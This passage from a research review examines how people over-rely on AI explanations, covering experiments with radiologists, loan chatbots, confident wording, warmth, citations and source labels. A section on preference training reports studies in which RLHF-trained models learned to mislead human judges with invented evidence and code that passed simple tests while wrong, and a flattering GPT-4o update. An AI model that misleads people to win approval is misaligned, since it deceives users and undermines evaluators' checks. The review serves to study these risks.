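The ranges in the last column separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct from cases where it was not. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists spotting GPT-4's errors better when they could follow its reasoning. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. The step-by-step advice was also right more often, which alone could have raised their accuracy.

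The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways, but the results differed, so it remains uncertain whether the reasoning itself helped. An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning over the other formats. When they kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the barely explained diagnosis, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The second method is fairer to the other formats, but it discards the cases where the advice differed most.

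Still, there is no sign that the longer explanation did harm, since radiologists agreed no more with a wrong diagnosis when it came with about 190 words of argument than when the answer was much shorter. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a consistent paragraph of explanation made wrong answers more acceptable. The most likely reason is that radiologists could compare each step with the scan, while most of Theta's users in Kim and colleagues' experiment could check its claims only by opening a link.

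Despite their expertise, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed the top one in most of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of other possibilities. The list was also wrong in more cases than the other formats, and some of its errors may have been ones radiologists were likely to make anyway.

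The clearest evidence that explanations can help comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easy to check. Solving a large maze takes time, but anyone can follow a route drawn on it and see whether it runs into a wall.

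An explanation can help a user catch a wrong answer if it points to something outside itself that the user can check with less work than answering the question unaided. A user can check a route through a maze this way, and a radiologist can check a claim about a scan. Users can also easily judge whether the reasons fit together, but that doesn't check them against anything outside the explanation. Even an easy check doesn't help people who skip it, such as those who accepted that 213 million is more than two-thirds of 430 million.

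For some questions, no explanation can provide such a check. When a system estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack in the next ten years, the patient cannot look up anything today that would show whether the estimate is right. An explanation of how age and blood pressure contributed may be useful for other reasons, but to decide whether to believe the estimate, the patient needs to know how well the system's past estimates have matched what happened.

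## One predictor shown as numbers, charts or conversation

A chatbot and a risk calculator usually differ in accuracy as well as in form, so people who prefer the chatbot could be responding sensibly to better answers. Researchers can rule this out by keeping one predictor and changing only how they present it. For example, one group sees its output as charts, while another asks a chatbot about it. Both groups get the same predictions, so if one group accepts more of them, the predictor's accuracy can't be the reason.

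This comparison works only if the presentation doesn't change the content. Charting software draws whatever the predictor calculated. A language model that turns the same figures into prose can omit some of them, or add reasons or opinions that didn't come from the predictor. It is also describing another system's output, whereas the models in the previous section mostly justified their own answers.

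### From figures to a paragraph

Most of these studies use feature attribution, which breaks a prediction down into each input's contribution. The usual method, SHAP, takes the difference between the prediction and the predictor's average output and divides it among the inputs.

Suppose a predictor uses only income and payment history to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. This applicant has a good income but has missed some payments.

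| What the predictor knows | Estimated chance of repayment |
|---|---|
| Neither (average applicant) | 60% |
| Income only | 70% |
| Payment history only | 40% |
| Both | 46% |

The effect of income depends on when the predictor learns it. Income raises the estimate by 10 points if it comes first (60 to 70) and by 6 if it comes second (40 to 46), so SHAP gives it the average, +8. Payment history lowers the estimate by 20 points if it comes first and by 24 if it comes second, for an average of −22. The contributions always add up to the prediction:

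60 (average) + 8 (income) − 22 (payment history) = 46%

With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could arrive. A dashboard would draw the contributions as bars, a short one for income and a longer one in the opposite direction for payment history. A language model might write this instead:

*The applicant's good income supports the application. However, the missed payments suggest difficulty in managing money, and this outweighs the benefit of the income. The applicant is therefore unlikely to repay the loan.*

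The paragraph is easier to read, and it gets the direction and relative size of both contributions right. But "unlikely" hides how close 46% is to an even chance, and the remark about managing money didn't come from the predictor. SHAP measures how far each input moved the prediction, not why the input should matter or whether the prediction is right. A reader could easily think the reason added in the paragraph came from the predictor.

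### Loan decisions with charts or a chatbot

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI means explainable AI), compared charts with conversation in an experiment on loans. In it, 306 people judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts such as income and credit history. Participants decided first on their own and then again after seeing a predictor's answer, which was right for seven of the ten applicants. They earned a 5p bonus for each right decision.

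One group saw only the predictor's verdict. A second could also use a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts and a tool for changing an applicant's details to see how that would affect the verdict. Two more groups got these explanations from a scripted chatbot, which they operated with buttons and menus. One of the scripts also reminded people of the three facts that had mattered most to their first decision. The last group typed questions to a GPT-4 chatbot, which fetched the explanations and described them in its own words.

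| What participants saw | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | AI reliance | Self-reliance | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 76% | 70% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 90% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot with reminders | 85% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 87% | 93% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% |

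AI reliance and self-reliance are the two ratios defined earlier, for taking right advice after a wrong first answer and resisting wrong advice after a right one. The acceptance rates follow from the published averages, because everyone saw seven right verdicts and three wrong ones:

wrong verdicts accepted = (verdicts accepted − right decisions + 3) ÷ 2

The GPT-4 group accepted an average of 8.9 verdicts and made 6.3 right decisions, so they accepted 2.8 of the three wrong verdicts.

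Explanations increased over-reliance even without conversation. People who saw only the verdict accepted 70% of wrong verdicts, while those with the dashboard accepted 85%. Moving the same explanations into a scripted chatbot made little difference. With GPT-4, the figure rose to 93%, or about one more wrong verdict accepted for every four people than with the dashboard, while acceptance of right verdicts barely increased. Self-reliance also differed significantly between the GPT-4 and dashboard groups, although each person's score is based on at most three decisions.

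He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their registered plan, so its participants may have differed from those in the other groups. Using GPT-4 also changed more than the wording, because participants could ask for its opinion, and some asked whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy. If GPT-4 agreed with the predictor, its answer would have sounded like a second opinion supporting the same prediction.

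Saving effort doesn't explain the result, because the GPT-4 group was the most likely to accept a wrong verdict and also spent the longest on the study. It took an average of 62 minutes, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for those who saw only the verdict.

Yet accepting every verdict would have made 70% of their decisions right. All five groups did worse than that, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. The GPT-4 group rejected roughly nine right verdicts for every two wrong ones, whereas rejecting verdicts at random would have meant only about five right ones for every two wrong. Their main problem was therefore that they doubted the predictor on the wrong occasions. The researchers had made the wrong verdicts hard to spot by choosing two of the three from cases where the predictor was confident.

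### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand how something works. After looking through a few charts, a user may fall for this illusion and trust the predictor more than their understanding justifies. A chatbot that explains the charts smoothly could strengthen the illusion.

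Testing this requires measuring both how well people think they understand the predictor and how well they actually do. The dashboard and scripted chatbot groups rated their own understanding similarly. To measure actual understanding, the researchers compared the three facts each participant considered most important with SHAP's ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other three groups with explanations. This is surprising because the GPT-4 group had looked at SHAP explanations more often than people with the scripted chatbots.

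Trust and over-reliance followed different patterns. Only one of three trust scales, which measured how understandable and predictable the system seemed, differed significantly between groups. People with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot gave higher ratings than those who saw only the verdict. The GPT-4 group's ratings tended to fall in between, although that group accepted the largest number of wrong verdicts. According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was significant.

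The GPT-4 group's results partly fit the illusion, since that group over-relied most and did worst on the test of understanding. But across participants, those who matched SHAP's ranking more closely tended to have lower self-reliance (a correlation of −0.30), as did those who felt they understood more (−0.29). If an illusion were to blame, people who really understood the predictor should have been better at resisting its mistakes.

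The ranking is a doubtful test of understanding, including for the GPT-4 group, because someone who adopts the predictor's reasons as their own will match its ranking closely and also tend to agree with its verdicts. A better test would compare how well people predict the system's verdict on a new applicant with how well they expected to do. The illusion remains a plausible explanation for the over-reliance, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

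### Prose beside a chart

People feel they understand a chart better when a language model explains it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain predictors. The charts included a SHAP chart of one patient's risk of death and a heatmap of a suspected fault on a circuit board. Each person rated all seven charts both with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol.

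Agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 with the explanations, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The effects were similar when the 53 people who had failed an attention or honesty check were excluded. Understanding rose most for the two charts that people had found hardest to understand.

People whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to have a larger rise in trust, and this link accounted for nearly all of the average rise in trust. Truss and colleagues accept that the explanations may have helped people understand the charts or only created an illusion of understanding. Their experiment can't distinguish the two, because it didn't test comprehension or require anyone to accept or reject a prediction. People also spent only about 5% longer on each page when it included an explanation, a difference that was not statistically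 significant, even though the explanation for the circuit board ran to nearly 200 words. Either they skimmed the text or they spent less time on the chart.

The text also did more than describe the charts, because the researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to present each one as a decision-support tool and to mention any known improvements in accuracy. For the circuit board, it wrote that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The version without text omitted this result, which is a good reason to trust the system but doesn't make the chart easier to read. Some of the rise in trust may therefore have come from favourable evidence rather than clearer presentation.

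In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared two written replies to each question, so the ratings could not reflect a preference for prose over charts. Users had asked the questions about loan and diabetes predictions. One reply came from a fixed template, and GPT-4o wrote the other from the same information. Twenty people rated the replies and found GPT-4o's more coherent, plausible and useful. Laypeople also rated GPT-4o's replies as more factually accurate than the templates, but AI experts rated them as less accurate.

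This looks like lay readers mistaking good writing for accuracy, but the evidence is weak because raters within each group agreed hardly better than chance about which replies were accurate. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.02 among the experts and 0.04 among the laypeople, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated this from only the three most consistent raters in each group. With so little agreement, the ratings can't show whether the experts had spotted real mistakes.

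*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, concluded that such prose makes readers more confident without improving their decisions, but its readers were language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of a predictor's weekly forecasts of one household's electricity use, then acted as judges in five tasks, standing in for people without technical training. Across 2,730 judgements, the explanations did not improve accuracy on any task.

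In the first task, the judges chose which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time when they saw the SHAP figures and the predictor's overall error rates, and 39.2% when they also saw the explanation. The explanation raised their confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not significant. Always choosing the most common range would have been right 48.3% of the time. Because the judges did worse than that with or without the explanation, the task gives little idea of whether prose would help a competent reader.

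Two of the other tasks support the conclusion more directly. One included a control text without useful content, and Lukassen and colleagues found that the presence of text, whatever it contained, accounted for the extra confidence. In the other, the predictor received inputs unlike its training data, and the language models acting as judges were worse at flagging its forecasts as unreliable when they saw explanations. If people react the same way, a written explanation could reassure them when the predictor is most likely to be wrong. But they may not, because language models may respond to text quite differently from human readers.

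### Whether conversation improves decisions

A chatbot could still be worth having if it helped people notice a predictor's mistakes. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested this with 42 people who forecast hourly bike rentals. They deliberately trained the predictor on too little data, so some of its patterns defied common sense, such as higher demand in strong wind. All participants saw charts of how each input affected the predictor's forecast. Some could also ask a chatbot questions, while the rest had a written list of questions and answers.

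After 16 practice forecasts with feedback, participants made new ones without help, for a bonus of up to £8. They then answered questions about how the predictor worked and where it went wrong.

| Measure | Chatbot | Written guide | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecasting error | 100.7 rentals | 97.9 rentals | 120.6 (predictor alone) |
| Right answers on how it works | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
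| Right answers on where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

None of the differences between the chatbot and the guide was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this, but with 42 people, the difference in forecasting error is uncertain by about 13 rentals either way. That is more than half of the average improvement over the predictor, so the chatbot could have made forecasts noticeably better or worse without the experiment detecting it. Participants also made only modest use of the help available.

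Both groups of bike forecasters did better than their predictor, whereas the participants judging loans did worse than theirs. The bike forecasters had practised with feedback, and the researchers had warned them that the predictor was flawed. They could also check its charts against what they knew about cycling in bad weather, but few people know as much about which strangers repay their loans.

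Figliè and colleagues had 134 factory managers use either a chatbot or a dashboard to examine simulated records of machine signals, alarms and maintenance. The managers had no predictor to follow. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, retrieved and summarised the same records that the dashboard displayed. Each manager completed three tasks of increasing difficulty and received an accuracy score for each.

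| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93.3% | 85.7% |
| Middle | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| Hardest | 47.0% | 50.2% |

The chatbot group averaged 75.6% across the three tasks and the dashboard group 73.0%, a difference that was not significant. The chatbot group led on the easiest task but not on the hardest. Because every manager did the tasks in the same order, practice or fatigue may have contributed to this change.

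Managers with the chatbot reported less mental effort on all three tasks, although the difference shrank by more than half from the first task to the last. On the hardest task, the chatbot made the work feel easier without making the answers more accurate, so managers who judged it by how hard they had to think would have overrated it.

Even so, the managers were not significantly more willing to base a decision solely on the chatbot's answers than solely on the dashboard. This is some evidence against a general preference for conversation, but they were only stating an intention.

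Figliè and colleagues recommend giving people both a chatbot and charts, so that they can check the chatbot's answers against the charts. The chatbot group in the bike experiment had both, but did no better than people with the same charts and a written guide.

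## Confident wording, length and the training behind them

A chatbot that describes a predictor's output changes several features of the presentation at once. Its text may sound more certain than the figures alone, run longer than a chart's caption, or be friendlier and easier to read. Other experiments, which varied these features more selectively, give some idea of which ones raise trust and whether any help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

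Two of the ideas behind this work are older than chatbots. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easily read statements true more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked people to compare imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chance that various shares would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser with the more extreme estimates and to think that adviser more knowledgeable, even though the estimates were overconfident. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. It works reasonably well if people who sound sure usually know more. With a language model, it works only if the wording is more confident when the answer is more likely to be right.

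### Stated confidence and length

Steyvers and colleagues, who introduced the calibration and discrimination gaps, tested this with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table compares the discrimination scores of these estimates with those of the models' own probabilities, which participants never saw.

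| Model | Answers right | Discrimination, model's probabilities | Discrimination, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Given one right answer and one wrong one, readers would pick the right one about three times in five, compared with about three times in four for someone choosing by the models' probabilities.

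Readers overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers selected questions to cover every level of model confidence, which gave the models an unusually large share of hard ones. Even someone who knew roughly how well GPT-3.5 usually did could have overestimated it here. But the selection doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones.

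In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that the researchers had asked the models to write with low, medium or high confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and at one of three lengths. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third kind, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the level of confidence. The researchers varied confidence and length without regard to how likely the answer was to be right.

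Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure" and with each increase in length. The longer versions did not seem to make them better judges. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest, and the analysis favoured no real difference. The long versions also contained more reasons, so length alone may not explain the rise in confidence.

Models can invent reasons for doubt as well as for confidence. Asked what two carts have in common after one runs into the other and sticks to it, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible while they are stuck together.

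Wording is more useful when it matches the probability the model assigns to its answer. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on a low-probability answer. In this subset, both gaps narrowed for all three models. However, nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence. Over time, people might trust such a chatbot's hedges more or stop noticing them.

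Matched wording didn't improve people's own answers either. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to pick an answer, those who had help from GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, almost the same as GPT-3.5's 52%. Across both models, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model scored 39%. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they had no better answer to use instead. Someone who also had a specialised tool would have one, so an accurate "I'm not sure" should help them more than it helped these participants.

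### Confident wording in four languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how often people act on confident wording. The participants were 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, who did half of the task in English. They saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

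On average across the four languages, people relied on confidently worded replies 65.42% of the time. To estimate the danger, the researchers combined this with how often a model's confident answers were wrong:

over-reliance risk = share of confident answers people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

| Language | Confident answers relied on | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Over-reliance risk |
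|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the risk ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. The experiment couldn't test this, because participants never saw the answers and so couldn't reject an implausible one. The reliance rates also come from geography trivia, while the error rates come from multiple-choice exam questions. A reliance rate of 66% isn't excessive in itself, because 89% of GPT-4o's confident English answers to the exam questions were right. Participants could look up the answer, which makes relying on the AI harder to justify, although that takes time.

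The table also gives the risk per confident answer, rather than across all answers. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones. In Japanese, it hedged 59% of its answers, so at most 41% used strong wording. Multiplying these shares by the risks gives about 3.1 wrong but trusted confident answers per 100 answers in English, 5.1 in German and no more than 4.8 in Japanese. By this count, confident wording is a greater danger to German speakers than to Japanese speakers. But hedging protected readers less in Japanese than in English, because the same people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese.

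The researchers had to show the models examples of these phrases to get them to use any. Rathi and colleagues point out that language models seldom express a level of confidence unless someone asks for it, and that people rely on a plain statement even more than on an emphatic one. So users will believe a chatbot that doesn't claim certainty, as long as it doesn't express doubt, and most ordinary answers don't.

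### Complexity and legal advice

Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, found that people preferred the shorter and harder to read of two texts, which suggests that length and ease of reading are not enough to persuade them. They collected 18 questions on UK traffic, planning and property law, each with one paragraph of advice from GPT-4o and another from a lawyer. For each question, participants saw one of the two paragraphs and rated how confident they would feel acting on it, from 1 to 9.

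| What participants knew | People | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden (repeat) | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People preferred GPT-4o's advice by half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the repeat when they didn't know who had written it. The difference was not significant when they knew the author. A further 110 people tried to tell which texts came from a model and did only slightly better than chance, with a discrimination score of 0.59.

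GPT-4o's advice was shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to their 170, but harder to read. On a scale where higher scores mean more difficult text, it scored 72 and the lawyers' advice scored 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they didn't vary complexity separately, and the texts differed in other ways. In the first two experiments, three of GPT-4o's 18 answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer". The researchers removed these phrases only when testing whether people could identify the source.

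The content of the advice also differed. One person asked what to do after their council rejected their plan for a metal fence. GPT-4o advised them to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless special protections apply to the property or area. If the lawyer was right, a reader who followed GPT-4o's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build. The researchers did not assess whether any of the advice was accurate, so the ratings can't show whether people preferred the worse answer.

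Even a high rating may not mean that someone would rely on the model's view of the law. All three GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend getting professional or legal advice, compared with only one of the three matching answers from the lawyers. Almost anyone could feel confident following that recommendation. The experiments show that people find a model's legal writing at least as easy to act on as a specialist's, but they reveal little about which feature of the writing is responsible.

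### Warmth

A friendly tone is easier to isolate because a model can add it to an answer without changing the facts. In the experiment where people could check a chatbot's answers on Google, Yazan and colleagues gave about half of the 199 participants a neutral chatbot and the rest a warm one. The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the subject further.

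The paper concludes that warmth increased over-reliance, because people agreed significantly more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.030) but not when it was right (p = 0.057). But those two results are nearly the same. In the statistical model, which adjusts for factors such as trust and familiarity with the topic, warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by about 2.1 and with a right answer by about 1.9. The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to accept any answer. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy or on agreement across all answers.

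The two chatbots may not have differed enough in warmth for a strong test. Participants rated the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66, so even the neutral one seemed fairly friendly. A specialised tool that returns only a score would presumably seem much colder than either, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Citations

Unlike tone or length, a citation gives readers something to check. But most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link, so much of the effect of citations may come from their mere presence.

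For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (March 2024), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant links, found by searching Google for a match to the answer, while others got random links taken from someone else's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations earned no more trust than one. They trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant ones, though the paper reports that even random links raised trust more than no links did.

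Participants checked the links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, which meant only resting the mouse on a citation to see the web address. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check, but seeing an irrelevant address could equally have caused the doubt. When people checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. Random citations therefore seem to stop raising trust once a reader looks at them.

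In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers taken from Google's AI summaries on subjects such as gun control and vaccination. Adding references raised people's trust and their willingness to share the answer by the same amount whether the links were valid, broken or invented. Ding and colleagues may have found a difference because of the kind of bad link they used. Readers can recognise a link to an unrelated website from its address, but they have to try opening an invented link to a plausible source to find out that it is bad.

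Li and Aral also presented the same text to some people as an ordinary search result. These people trusted it more than those who believed AI had written it, so the references offset some distrust of AI rather than adding to a general faith in it.

### How training rewards a persuasive style

Language models don't have to write in this way. Their style comes partly from the text they learned from and partly from later training on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual method, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, called a reward, such that:

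chance that raters prefer answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

This has the same form as the chess rating formula given earlier, with answers in place of players and raters' choices in place of games. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The reward measures which answer raters chose, so it can favour a wrong answer when raters miss the error. In an invented example, raters comparing a right answer with a wrong one spot the error 20% of the time and choose the right answer. In the remaining comparisons, they go by the wording, choosing the more confident answer 70% of the time, or choosing at random if both are equally confident.

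| Comparison | Raters' choice | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, one confident and one hedged | Confident, 70% | 0.85 |
| One right and one wrong, equally confident | Right, 60% | 0.41 |
| Right but hedged, against wrong but confident | Wrong, 56% | 0.24 |

In this example, sounding confident earns about twice as much reward as being right. Confidence is also easier to learn, because a model can drop a hedge even when it can't find the right answer. Raters would have to spot about 29% of errors before the hedged right answer earned as much reward as the confident wrong one. The same reasoning applies to length, warmth or any other feature that raters like.

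Steyvers and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer detailed and generally longer explanations, and suggest that training on these preferences may make models' explanations too convincing. Rathi and colleagues report a similar suggestion about certainty. Neither group tested these suggestions by comparing models before and after such training.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models of the time on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After the training, the models were more likely to convince people but no more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading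 questions and 18 for the programs.

The researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone. On the reading questions, the trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and, even when wrong, could pass the simple tests people were likely to try. These changes affected content as well as style, so learning to ignore a confident tone would not have protected readers from most of them.

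The experiment used older models and judges who were short of time, so its figures don't describe current chatbots. Later work supports the mechanism but suggests that preference training doesn't have to produce overconfidence if developers check for it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models tended to favour answers with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. When the researchers corrected the rewards for this, their models were better calibrated and performed about as well on other measures.

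In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Like flattery, confident wording can win approval without making an answer more accurate.

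Preference training may not be the only cause. Steyvers and colleagues hypothesise that explanations may also be overconfident because language models produce text one piece at a time. Once a model has written "The answer is B", the most likely continuation is text that supports B, even if B was only slightly more probable than C. On this view, the explanation would be overconfident whatever raters preferred. The two causes could operate together, and the evidence described here doesn't show how much each contributes.

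### A probability beside a confident paragraph

Many specialised tools avoid this problem because of how they are built. Developers usually fit a risk calculator to recorded outcomes and check its probabilities against what happened, a process that doesn't reward confident wording. However, the calculator's output can look weak next to a chatbot's.

Suppose a calculator and a chatbot give the same yes-or-no answers to 100 questions. The calculator gives half of its answers a 95% chance of being right and the other half 60%, and these figures are accurate. Each system then makes 22.5 errors on average, 20 of them among the answers marked 60%. A calculator user with time to check only 50 answers could check those and expect to find nearly 90% of the errors. The chatbot states all 100 answers in the same confident tone, so its user has to choose 50 without guidance and can expect to find only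 half the errors. The calculator is more useful, but someone who judged the two by how sure they sounded would prefer the chatbot.

Steyvers and colleagues' discrimination scores suggest that this information really is lost. Li and Aral's results suggest that displaying it somewhat reduces trust in a system. They coloured parts of some AI answers to show where the system had high or low confidence. People trusted these answers less than uncoloured ones and were less willing to share them. This was true even when green marked the high-confidence passages, but those answers also had low-confidence passages in orange, so the experiment didn't test an answer marked as high-confidence throughout.

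Lower trust isn't necessarily bad. In the car-buying experiment, marking doubtful measurements in red helped people with the choice designed to mislead them. But they had no other tool to turn to, and could only ask again or ignore the red figure. Someone who gets "60%" from a calculator can instead take an unqualified answer from a chatbot open in another window. None of these experiments gave people that option, so they don't show how many would take it.

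## How users judge a system's reliability

A calculator's "60%" is useful only to someone with reason to believe it. People rarely know how accurate a tool or chatbot is, so they have to judge from other evidence, such as what it is called, how it has done on other questions, or whether its earlier answers turned out to be right.

### Specialist labels

Older research suggests that a specialist label should make users trust a tool more. In *Switching channels*, Leshner, Reeves and Nass (1998) found that people rated the same television news stories more highly when told they came from a specialist news channel rather than a general one. Koh and Sundar, in *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents*, examined whether people would trust a wine recommendation more from a site such as wine.com, whose name implies expertise, than from a general retailer such as costco.com.

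By the same reasoning, people should trust an AI system built for health advice more than ChatGPT. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested this with 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Participants read three conversations in which a fictional person asked for advice about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, going to hospital with chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. Some read that the advice came from a registered nurse replying through a patient portal, others that it came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and others that it came from ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

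| Rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the person should follow it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The first two rows cover the cholesterol and chest questions. On every measure, the human nurse scored highest and the AI nurse scored no higher than ChatGPT. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have detected quite a small benefit from the specialist label. Allowing for sampling error, the AI nurse's advantage in credibility was at most about a tenth of a point. The researchers removed anyone who failed to identify the source correctly, so inattention can't explain the result.

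Landrum and colleagues suggest that people may already consider ChatGPT competent on health, or may trust it because they know it, but not the AI nurse. If familiarity is the reason, the AI nurse might have done better against an unknown general-purpose chatbot. The name "ChatGPT" also seemed to influence the Japanese students who moved further towards its bare estimates than towards other students'. A third possibility is that participants saw only one source, with nothing to compare it to. Someone choosing between two systems might pay more attention to which one was built for the job.

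Whether the advice matched people's expectations mattered about as much as who gave it. All of the advice was meant to be accurate, but some was counterintuitive, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated intuitive advice 3.46 for credibility and counterintuitive advice 3.12. The gap was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for cholesterol. This is a problem for any accurate system, because its advice is most valuable when it corrects what the user would otherwise have done.

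The specialist label seemed to matter to people who were sceptical of doctors and confident in managing their own health. The more sceptical they were, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was (a correlation of 0.18), but there was no such link for ChatGPT. The finding was exploratory, and scepticism accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the AI nurse's ratings.

### Human and AI labels

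A label and the text beneath it can affect trust in opposite directions. In *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by mislabelling some of the text. They took health professionals' answers to common questions, such as how to treat burns, and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. Each answer was labelled as written by either human professionals or AI. In an online survey, 142 people each read answers from only one of the two sources, and in a laboratory study, 40 people read answers from both. Participants in both studies rated their trust from 1 to 5.

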